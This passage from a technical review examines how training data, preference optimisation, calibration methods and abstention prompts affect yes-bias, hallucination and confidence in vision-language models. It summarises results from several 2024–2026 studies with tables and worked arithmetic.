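Ten annotators checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable, so a fair number of the training answers were wrong.

To test the hypothesis, Liu and colleagues varied the ratio of positive to negative training examples. The model got fewer than 10% of the negative questions right when trained only on positive examples, and 10% of the positive questions right when trained only on negative ones. With two positives for every negative, accuracy was 95% on positive questions and between 50% and 60% on negative ones. With equal numbers, it was 92% on positive questions and more than 80% on negative ones. With twice as many negatives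 as positives, accuracy on positive questions fell to 87%, and accuracy on negative ones stayed in the eighties.

The training mix can therefore shift a model's bias strongly toward yes or no. The balanced model also seems to have distinguished the two kinds of question better, with a d' of at least 2.2, compared with less than 2.0 for the model trained on the two-to-one mix. But GPT-4 generated both the training and test questions, so the model may have learned to recognise how GPT-4 words a misleading question.

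Results on other tests are mixed. On MME, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy rose from 62% to 69% on questions whose answer was yes and from 55% to 78% on those whose answer was no. Accuracy rose on both kinds of question, so the model did more than shift towards no. It also had little yes-bias to correct on MME, since its original accuracies imply that it said yes only about 54% of the time. Liu and colleagues credit the gain on positive questions to the greater variety of tasks in their data.

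After training on hundreds of thousands of new instructions, many of them negative, mPLUG-Owl reached 86% accuracy on POPE's random questions but only 65% on its adversarial ones. Its accuracies and F1 scores imply that it still said yes to about a quarter of the random absent objects, half of the popular ones and two thirds of the adversarial ones, which suited the scene.

The idea still gained support. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists adding negative data among the main ways to reduce hallucination by changing the training set. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) attributes the benefit of LRV-Instruction to models learning to answer "No" to misleading instructions, and then tailors the training data to each model's hallucinations.

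### Pairs of answers that differ in one detail

A model can also learn from wrong answers directly. *VaPR* uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which gives the model a right and a wrong answer to the same question and trains it to favour the right one. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(α [ln(p_right / q_right) − ln(p_wrong / q_wrong)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and q is the probability it gave before this training. Before the training starts, p equals q and the loss is 0.69. With α = 1, doubling the probability of the right answer and halving that of the wrong one lowers the loss to 0.22.

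Wadhawan and colleagues worried that a model could lower this loss by learning something irrelevant, such as a preference for shorter answers. They therefore had GPT-4o change only the part of the right answer that mattered. For example, it changed "four" to "six" in "There are four planes visible in the image." In their 30,000 pairs, the two answers differ in length by 3 tokens on average, compared with 15 to 27 in four earlier datasets. For the yes/no questions, they used equal numbers of yes and no answers and expanded these answers into longer responses.

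On NaturalBench, where half the right answers are "yes", the original LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models favoured "yes". After the training, this bias was much smaller, and some models answered "no" more often than "yes". The shift was largest in LLaVA-1.5-13B. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute it to better perception and reasoning. Better perception should bring the yes-rate closer to 50%, but it doesn't readily explain why some models came to favour "no", so the threshold for answering "yes" probably moved as well.

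The scores don't show how much each contributed. LLaVA-1.5-13B's NaturalBench score rose from 14.9 to 18.2, while its POPE score only rose from 86.0 to 86.3. A weaker lean toward yes can alone raise the NaturalBench score. Comparing the trained model with the original plus a constant, as Lee did for RLAIF-V, would show how much of the gain remains after accounting for that lean.

The most useful control in *VaPR* is ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and right answers, without the wrong answers. This lowered the NaturalBench scores of all six models, from 32.0 to 23.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gains therefore depended on the contrast between right and wrong answers, since balancing the yes/no answers was not enough to produce them.

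### When training on hard negatives produces more yeses

A hard negative is a wrong answer that differs from the right one in a single detail. It isn't the same as a question whose answer is no. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Ranjith Chodavarapu, November 2026) found that training LLaVA-1.5-7B on hard negatives made it answer yes far more often.

The training set had 1,996 questions about positions, colours, counts, and parts and wholes. Each had one right option and two hard negatives. For "Where is the person relative to the car?", the right option might be "right of" and the wrong ones "left of" and "above". Chodavarapu scored each option by the average log-probability of its tokens and added up three losses:

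- The language-modelling loss rewards a high score for the right answer.
- The contrastive loss, with a weight of 0.5, penalises the model unless the right answer scores at least 0.5 above each wrong one. If the lead over a wrong answer is only 0.3, the penalty for it is 0.2.
- The ranking loss, with a weight of 0.3, turns the three scores into probabilities and rewards a high probability for the right answer.

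The first version mistakenly averaged over every token in the sequence, 96.7% of which were placeholders for the image. The placeholders are the same whichever answer follows, so the right answer scored only 0.004 above the wrong ones on average, which gave the contrastive and ranking losses almost no signal. The corrected version averaged over the answer tokens only, which raised the gap to 0.83.

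Each version had three training runs with different random seeds, and Chodavarapu also trained one model on the right answers alone. These are the results on 444 adversarial POPE questions, in per cent. The false-alarm rates follow from the other columns:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.8 | 43.0 | 74.8 | 11.2 |
| Original loss | 61.0 | 86.3 | 97.3 | 75.3 |
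| Corrected loss | 77.0 | 61.7 | 88.7 | 34.7 |
| Right answers only | 77.3 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 31.5 |

The original loss probably did more to damage the model than to teach it, since the placeholders made up 99.3% of that loss. Accuracy also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The corrected loss reduced the standard deviation to less than one point, but it still tripled the false-alarm rate. Training on the right answers alone had nearly the same effect, so the contrast with wrong answers wasn't the cause.

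With the corrected loss, d' on these questions fell from 1.9 to 1.6, a difference that could be chance with 222 questions of each kind. The criterion went from +0.27 to −0.41, a clear shift towards yes. On random questions, the same shift raised accuracy by 2.6 points, because the original model had leaned towards no, even though false alarms rose from about 1% to 10%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in false alarms.

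The most likely reason is that the training never included a question whose answer was no. Every question was about objects in the image, and the right answer to a counting question was always at least two. A model could learn from this that anything a question mentions is in the image. Some evidence supports this explanation. Given a plain grey image and a counting question, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "0" 70% of the time before fine-tuning and 16% to 39% of the time after fine-tuning with the original loss.

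But that can't be the whole explanation. On true/false statements about positions, with the options in their usual order, the model said "true" 74% of the time before fine-tuning and 92% to 93% after fine-tuning with the corrected loss. When Chodavarapu trained it only on the spatial questions, it said "true" 75% to 80% of the time, although those questions were also about objects that were present. Testing the spatial-only model on POPE would show whether its false alarms about objects stayed low too.

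### What the grey image revealed

The grey image also served as a control for the training as a whole. If a model gains as much without the image as with it, it has learned something about the questions rather than how to use the image. After training with the corrected loss, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the study's own test rose from 48.5% to 51.1% with the image and from 39.2% to 44.6% without it. On spatial questions, the image added 8.8 points before training and nothing afterwards.

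Of the other two models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained 6.9 points with the image and 3.6 without it, while Idefics2-8B's accuracy with the image hardly changed. On spatial questions from another benchmark, CV-Bench, all three models improved, by 3.2 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 23.1 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 6.0 for Idefics2-8B, and these gains depended on the image. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model better at answering spatial questions from an image while making it answer yes too often to other questions. Only LLaVA-1.5-7B was tested on POPE, so the increase in yes answers may not occur in other models.

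### Balanced pairs from a model's own mistakes

Another study from November 2026 did include questions whose answer is no, exactly as many as questions whose answer is yes, but some versions of its training still raised the yes-rate. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) generated millions of pairs of yes/no questions from image annotations. The two questions in a pair are about the same image and have opposite answers, such as "Is there a white drape in the image?" and "Is there a purple drape in the image?" They kept pairs on which Qwen3-VL-8B had made a mistake and trained the model on 12,000 of them.

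The researchers first had to deal with wrong labels. One of them checked 100 of the model's apparent mistakes and found that 45 were clearly mistakes, 37 had wrong labels, and 18 were ambiguous. They therefore had three other models answer each question without seeing the label, and kept a pair only if the majority agreed with both labels. Only a third of the pairs passed.

In the main version, the model learned to give the answer and then the fact behind it, as in "No, there is one truck, not six." Half the training examples were "replay", which here means general instructions, mostly with the model's own earlier responses as the right answers. This table compares that version with two variants, each from a single training run. The last two columns are for POPE with Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels, and all figures are in per cent:

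| Training | Held-out mistakes corrected | Both right in newly labelled pairs | Yes-rate | Share of yeses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 87.4 | 44.1 | 92.4 |
| Answer and fact, with replay | 82.8 | 92.8 | 43.6 | 92.7 |
| Bare yes or no, with replay | 84.0 | 93.7 | 51.7 | 81.3 |
| Answer and fact, no replay | 84.1 | 93.6 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

The two variants that answered yes most often on POPE did best in the first two columns, so neither of those measures would have revealed the bias toward yes. Assuming yes is the right answer to about 43% of the corrected questions, the false-alarm rate rose from about 6% to 17% with bare answers, and to nearly 40% without replay.

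It is unclear why training on balanced pairs would raise the yes-rate. The model's mistakes about objects may have been mostly misses, where it answered no although the object was present. Wrong answers produce a larger loss than right ones, so training would push harder towards yes even with equal numbers of both answers. Qi and Wang didn't test that. By contrast, training on ORIC's small balanced set slightly lowered the same model's yes-rate, which suggests that balancing the answers doesn't determine whether the yes-rate rises or falls.

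A question's wording can also be connected to its answer even when the counts are equal. Of the 2,400 training pairs with a negation, such as "is there no toaster to the left of a knife?", 2,254 were about objects that were present and 146 about absent ones. The trained model corrected 88.9% of the held-out mistakes on negations, but its accuracy on newly labelled pairs about absent objects fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. When Qi and Wang skipped the label check, that accuracy fell to 4.0%.

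Another new error appeared in photographs from a different source. When objects were under something, the original model wrongly agreed that they were on it 11.7% of the time, and the trained model did so 70.3% of the time. Given a choice of captions for the same photographs, the trained model still picked the right one every time.

### Rules for training and testing

The training set should balance yes and no answers within each question type and each common wording. It needs questions about plausible objects that are absent from the image, where the answer is no, and counting questions where the answer is zero. Wrong options in multiple-choice questions are not a substitute for these. People or several other models should check the labels before training, especially for examples that a model appears to have gotten wrong.

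Researchers should mix in general training data and compare bare answers with answers that state the relevant fact. Before a long run, they should also measure how much of the loss comes from the answer tokens, which would have revealed the placeholder problem in a few minutes.

At least one test should use a different generator, different photographs and a different form of question, and it should not be used to choose any settings. In both November studies, the POPE results showed a bias that the researchers' own test questions did not show.

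Training needs the same controls as other remedies. The most important are separate figures for hits and false alarms, and a comparison with the original model plus a fitted constant. Because training results also vary from run to run, researchers should use at least three random seeds and report the result for each.

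## Correcting the confidence and letting the model abstain

Constants and further training can change which answers a model gives, but the confidence attached to those answers may still be too high or too low, and correcting it takes a separate step. If the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well enough, the system can also withhold the least certain answers.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

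Temperature scaling divides the yes/no margin m by a positive constant T, giving m/T. Platt scaling multiplies m by a positive constant a and adds an intercept b, giving a·m + b. An evaluator fits the constants on held-out questions by minimising the average of −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the right answer.

Suppose T is 2, a is 0.5 and b is −1. Margins of 1.2 and −1.2 then change as follows:

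| | Margin of 1.2 | Margin of −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | yes, 77% confident | no, 77% confident |
| Temperature scaling | 0.6: yes, 65% confident | −0.6: no, 65% confident |
| Platt scaling | −0.4: no, 60% confident | −1.6: no, 83% confident |

Temperature scaling never turns a yes into a no, because dividing the margin by a positive number can't change its sign. Platt scaling can change the sign because it also adds an intercept. When its slope a is 1, Platt scaling is the same as adding a constant to every margin. Neither method changes the order of the margins, so neither helps the model tell present objects from absent ones.

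The intercept can correct a leaning model's confidence even when no answer changes. The model in the earlier example is always 80% confident, but its yeses are right 65% of the time and its noes 95%. The best temperature is 1, which changes nothing, because the model is right 80% of the time overall. Platt scaling with a = 1.29 and b = −1.16 lowers the confidence of the yeses to 65% and raises that of the noes to 95%.

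This only works if the evaluator fits the constants to the margin. Many studies instead correct the confidence in whichever answer the model gave. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a multiple-choice answer is right from signals that include its token probability, the model's stated confidence and the agreement between the two. With token probability alone, their formula is Platt scaling. But such a correction gives every answer with 80% confidence the same new value, so it can't raise confidence in the noes while lowering confidence in the yeses.

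### Overconfidence on medical images

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested whether larger models or better prompts would make such corrections unnecessary. They gave eight general-purpose open models questions from three collections of medical images and measured confidence by the agreement among 20 sampled answers:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE |
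|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2 | 86.0 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5 | 94.3 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1 | 95.4 | 0.307 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4 | 77.4 | 0.227 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8 | 81.1 | 0.204 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9 | 76.7 | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4 | 64.0 | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2 | 75.1 | 0.285 |

Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. To see whether size helped, Byun and colleagues compared each model with the next larger one in its family, separately for different types of question. The larger model was better calibrated in eight of the 15 comparisons and worse in seven.

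Prompting didn't reliably help either. The prompts tested included requests for step-by-step reasoning, warnings of penalties for misplaced confidence, and requests to state confidence in a separate step. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking for several candidate answers, each with its own confidence, lowered the average ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.356. Platt scaling lowered it to 0.042. On closed questions, such as yes/no questions, Platt scaling lowered it from 0.243 to 0.038.

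Platt scaling made the confidence more accurate on average but left its AUROC unchanged, so the confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A wrong answer that had higher confidence than a right one before scaling still has higher confidence afterwards. Changing their order requires information about the answers beyond the original confidence.

Byun and colleagues therefore added a hallucination score from an existing method called VASE. It samples ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered version, then uses the differences between the two sets to estimate how likely the answer is to be ungrounded in the image. Their correction combines this score h with the original confidence c:

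corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·c + b·h + d))

They fit a, b and d on labelled questions. The fitted b was never positive, so a higher hallucination score never raised the confidence. Two answers with the same original confidence can get different corrected confidences.

This table shows the effect on confidence measured by sampling. ACE, or adaptive calibration error, is like ECE but puts equal numbers of answers in each bin:

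| Questions and model | ACE, uncorrected | ACE, Platt | ACE, with hallucination score | AUROC, uncorrected or Platt | AUROC, with hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.214 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.551 | 0.639 |
| Closed, InternVL3-8B | 0.152 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.663 | 0.677 |
| Closed, LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.165 | 0.127 | 0.124 | 0.598 | 0.597 |
| Open-ended, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.400 | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.643 | 0.750 |
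| Open-ended, InternVL3-8B | 0.228 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.764 | 0.789 |
| Open-ended, LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.256 | 0.082 | 0.096 | 0.706 | 0.725 |

The hallucination score hardly changed calibration beyond what Platt scaling had achieved, but it raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points across all eight models and both ways of measuring confidence, and by 7.3 points on open-ended questions. The method needs only 100 to 200 labelled examples, but the score requires 20 extra answers to every question.

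On closed questions, the yes/no margin worked better than the hallucination score. Using the margin in the same formula raised AUROC by a further 15.0 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 6.3 points for InternVL3-8B. One likely reason is that agreement among 20 answers is too coarse a measure. On one collection's closed questions, the AUROC of that measure for Qwen3-VL-32B was exactly 0.5 in every test, as it would be if all 20 answers always agreed. Even when the answers all agree, the margin can distinguish a probability of 99% from one of 99.99%. Since Byun and colleagues didn't separate yeses from noes, their results can't show whether these corrections fix the confidence of a model that leans toward one answer.

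### Training a confidence estimator with black images

*Grounded or Guessing?* (May 2026) introduces Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking (BICR), a less compute-intensive way to add information about the image. A small neural network reads the vision-language model's internal activity at the end of the question, before the model answers, and estimates the chance that the answer will be right. During training, the network also receives the activity from the same question paired with a black image. When the model's answer to the real image is correct, the training penalises the network unless its estimate is higher for the real image than for the black one by a set amount. After training, the method needs only the real image.

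*Grounded or Guessing?* trained these networks on questions from GQA and tested them on GQA, POPE and five other datasets. Averaged over five vision-language models, BICR had an ECE of 0.071 and an AUROC of 0.786. A similar network trained without black images scored 0.093 and 0.766. BICR's training also rewards a low Brier score, which explains part of the difference, but removing only the comparison with black images lowered its AUROC by 3.3 points.

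The gains were smallest on POPE, which the paper attributes to how many of its questions a model can answer from language alone. The comparison with a black image may also work better for "yes" answers than for "no" answers. If a photograph contains no dog, "no" is the right answer to "Is there a dog?" for both the photograph and the black image, so there is little reason for confidence to be lower with the black image. Separate results for the two answers would show whether this matters.

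### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

*VL-Calibration*, published in April 2026, trains the model itself to state its confidence more accurately. The model describes the image, works through the problem, and gives one confidence for the description (v) and another for the reasoning (r). The overall confidence is their harmonic mean, 2vr/(v + r), which gives more weight to the lower value. If v is 90% and r is 30%, the overall confidence is 45%, while an ordinary average would be 60%.

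The training uses reinforcement learning with a reward made up of three weighted terms:

- 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one
- minus the squared difference between the overall confidence and that 1 or 0
- minus the squared difference between the visual confidence and an estimate of how certain the description is.

The second term is a Brier score with its sign reversed. The third needs an estimate because the training data has no labels for whether a description is correct. *VL-Calibration* masks 80% of the image and measures how much the model's probabilities for the words of its description change. It combines this change with how concentrated the original probabilities were, so a description counts as certain if it depends strongly on the image and the model had few likely alternatives for each word. When an answer receives a lower reward than the model's other attempts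 at the same question, the training also penalises the least certain words of the description up to 10% more.

After training on 12,000 questions, Qwen3-VL-4B's average ECE on 13 benchmarks fell from 0.421 to 0.098, and its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. Some of the improvement in ECE comes from the higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. A fairer comparison is with RLCR, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to train a single confidence score. It reached 70.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.167. Splitting the confidence in two without supervising the visual part lowered the ECE only to 0.164. Adding the estimate of visual certainty lowered it to 0.121, and the extra penalty on uncertain words lowered it to 0.098.

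The trained model's confidence also depended on having an image. On a set of maths problems, its average confidence was 83% with the images and 22% without them. The untrained model's confidence fell only from 93% to 70%.

### Whether the confidence depends on the reasoning

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) questioned whether such a model bases its confidence on what it has written. They changed parts of its trajectory (their term for the description, reasoning and answer together) to see whether its confidence changed too.

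They first replaced one part at a time with an alternative and compared the model's probabilities for each confidence score from 0 to 10. When they replaced the description, these probabilities stayed nearly the same in about 40% of comparisons for the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B and in 82% to 90% for the version trained with VL-Calibration. But the alternative descriptions were supposed to be true to the image and lead to the same answer, so the confidence should change little. Replacing the answer with another candidate is a better test, because different answers to a maths problem can't normally both be right. The trained model's probabilities still stayed nearly the same in 78% to 89% of those comparisons.

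Next, Yang and colleagues prevented the model from attending to its description and reasoning when it stated its confidence, while leaving the answer visible. The untrained model's average confidence fell by 4.3 points, but the trained model's rose by 1.2 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. A difference near zero doesn't show that the model's confidence is independent of its reasoning, as they interpret it to. Good reasoning should raise confidence and bad reasoning should lower it, so the two effects can cancel out. A model that was perfectly calibrated both with and without its reasoning would have an average confidence equal to its accuracy in both cases.

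Their test with deliberate errors avoids that problem. They built 18,295 correct trajectories and made versions with one mistake in the description, the reasoning or the answer. The mistakes lowered the trained models' confidence by an average of only 5.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 6.5 for the 8-billion one. The untrained models' confidence fell slightly more, by 5.9 and 8.4 points. Some mistakes were hard to notice, since another model, asked which of two versions contained the error, was right only 72% to 76% of the time. The final answer also stayed correct when the mistake was in the description or reasoning. Even so, the confidence of a model that checked its work carefully should have fallen further.

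These results undermine the idea that low visual confidence means the model misread the image, and that high visual confidence means it checked its description. The low ECE is still valid, because it compares confidence with correctness regardless of where the confidence comes from. The model may be judging directly from the image and question, which would also explain why removing the image lowered its confidence so much.

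Yang and colleagues point out that a model could get a low ECE just by learning how often it is right on problems of each difficulty. Calibration learned that way may not carry over to other kinds of question. On GQA, which uses everyday photographs, the training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.200 to 0.223 and lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's from 0.338 to 0.246. AUROC fell by a point for both. Anyone using such a model for questions about objects should measure its calibration on those questions.

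### Why yeses and noes may need different cut-offs

The simplest way to let a model abstain is to set a confidence cut-off and withhold every answer below it. Coverage is the share of questions the model still answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the cut-off changes. If wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than correct ones, raising the cut-off lowers both risk and coverage.

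A single cut-off treats yeses and noes unequally when a model leans. Suppose a model answers 400 questions, 152 of which have the answer yes, and gives these results:

| Answer | Original confidence | Number | Right | Confidence after subtracting 1 from the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 95% | 100 | 87 | 87% |
| Yes | 75% | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| No | 75% | 100 | 89 | 89% |
| No | 95% | 100 | 98 | 98% |

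A no with 75% confidence is right slightly more often than a yes with 95% confidence, but a cut-off of 90% keeps that yes and withholds that no. This cut-off gives a coverage of 50% and a risk of 7.5%, with 13 wrong yeses and 2 wrong noes among the answers kept.

Using a confidence cut-off of 90% for yeses and 70% for noes raises coverage to 75%, with a risk of 8.7%. To reach the same coverage with a single cut-off, the system would have to accept a random half of the answers with 75% confidence, both yeses and noes, and the risk would be about 15%.

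The last column shows a simpler solution, which is to subtract 1 from every margin (Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −1). The confidence then matches the accuracy in all four groups, and a single cut-off of 80% accepts the same 300 answers as the two separate cut-offs. Correcting the margin keeps the questions in the same order from most likely no to most likely yes, but it can change which answers have the highest confidence, and therefore the risk-coverage curve. Dang and colleagues' final adjustment doesn't change the curve, because it adds the same constant to the log-odds that each answer is right, whether that answer is yes or no.

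Even with calibrated confidence, separate cut-offs for yes and no make sense when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a false alarm, 1 for a miss and 0.5 for abstaining. A yes with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 5(1 − p), which is less than 0.5 only if p is above 90%. A no with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above 50%.

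The evaluator should choose cut-offs on held-out photographs and report coverage and risk separately for yeses and noes. In the example, a cut-off of 88% on the corrected confidence would give a low risk of 6.5%, but only because the model would withhold every yes. The evaluator should also count how many present objects the model still reports, because a model that never reports any can have a low overall risk.

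### When the model decides whether to abstain

Instead of applying a cut-off, an application can rely on the model to say when it doesn't know. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested this in August 2026 with 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos and questions. One version of each pair contains enough information to answer. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early or the question itself has no answer. These are the shares of questions on which five of the 16 models abstained, in per cent, with an ordinary prompt and with one that told them to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient:

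| Model | Unanswerable, ordinary prompt | Answerable, ordinary prompt | Unanswerable, told to abstain | Answerable, told to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 1.5 | 78 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 1.5 | 83 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 10 | 0.6 | 57 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28 | 1.1 | 39 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 | 2.8 | 76 | 25.6 |

The instruction made all five models abstain more often, but its other effects differed. Judging by the rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro's d' for telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones rose from about 1.6 to 2.7, so the model did more than lower its threshold for abstaining. Gemma 4 E4B's d' fell from about 1.7 to 1.4, and the model abstained on a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

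Pramono and colleagues combine these rates into a score by multiplying accuracy on answerable questions by the difference between the two abstention rates, counting a negative difference as zero. A model that always or never abstains scores zero. The best score was 0.292 with the ordinary prompt and 0.568 with the instruction. *Dr. No* (2026) instead uses dual accuracy for paired multiple-choice questions, which is the share of pairs where the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the other.

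The models' internal activity often contained information about answerability that their answers didn't reflect. Pramono and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activity to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, depending on which sets of videos and questions they used for training and testing. They chose the best layer using the test labels, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. The classifiers worked about as well on unanswerable questions that the model had answered anyway.

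Adding the average difference in activity between unanswerable and answerable questions also made Qwen3-VL-8B abstain more when the prompt allowed it to. Abstention on answerable questions rose from 11% to 54% with such a prompt, but only from 0% to 1% without one. Developers who rely on the model to abstain should therefore tell it when to do so, then measure how often it abstains on answerable and unanswerable questions with that exact prompt. TRAPSBench doesn't compare yeses with noes, so for yes/no questions an evaluator also has to check whether the model withholds one answer more readily than the other.
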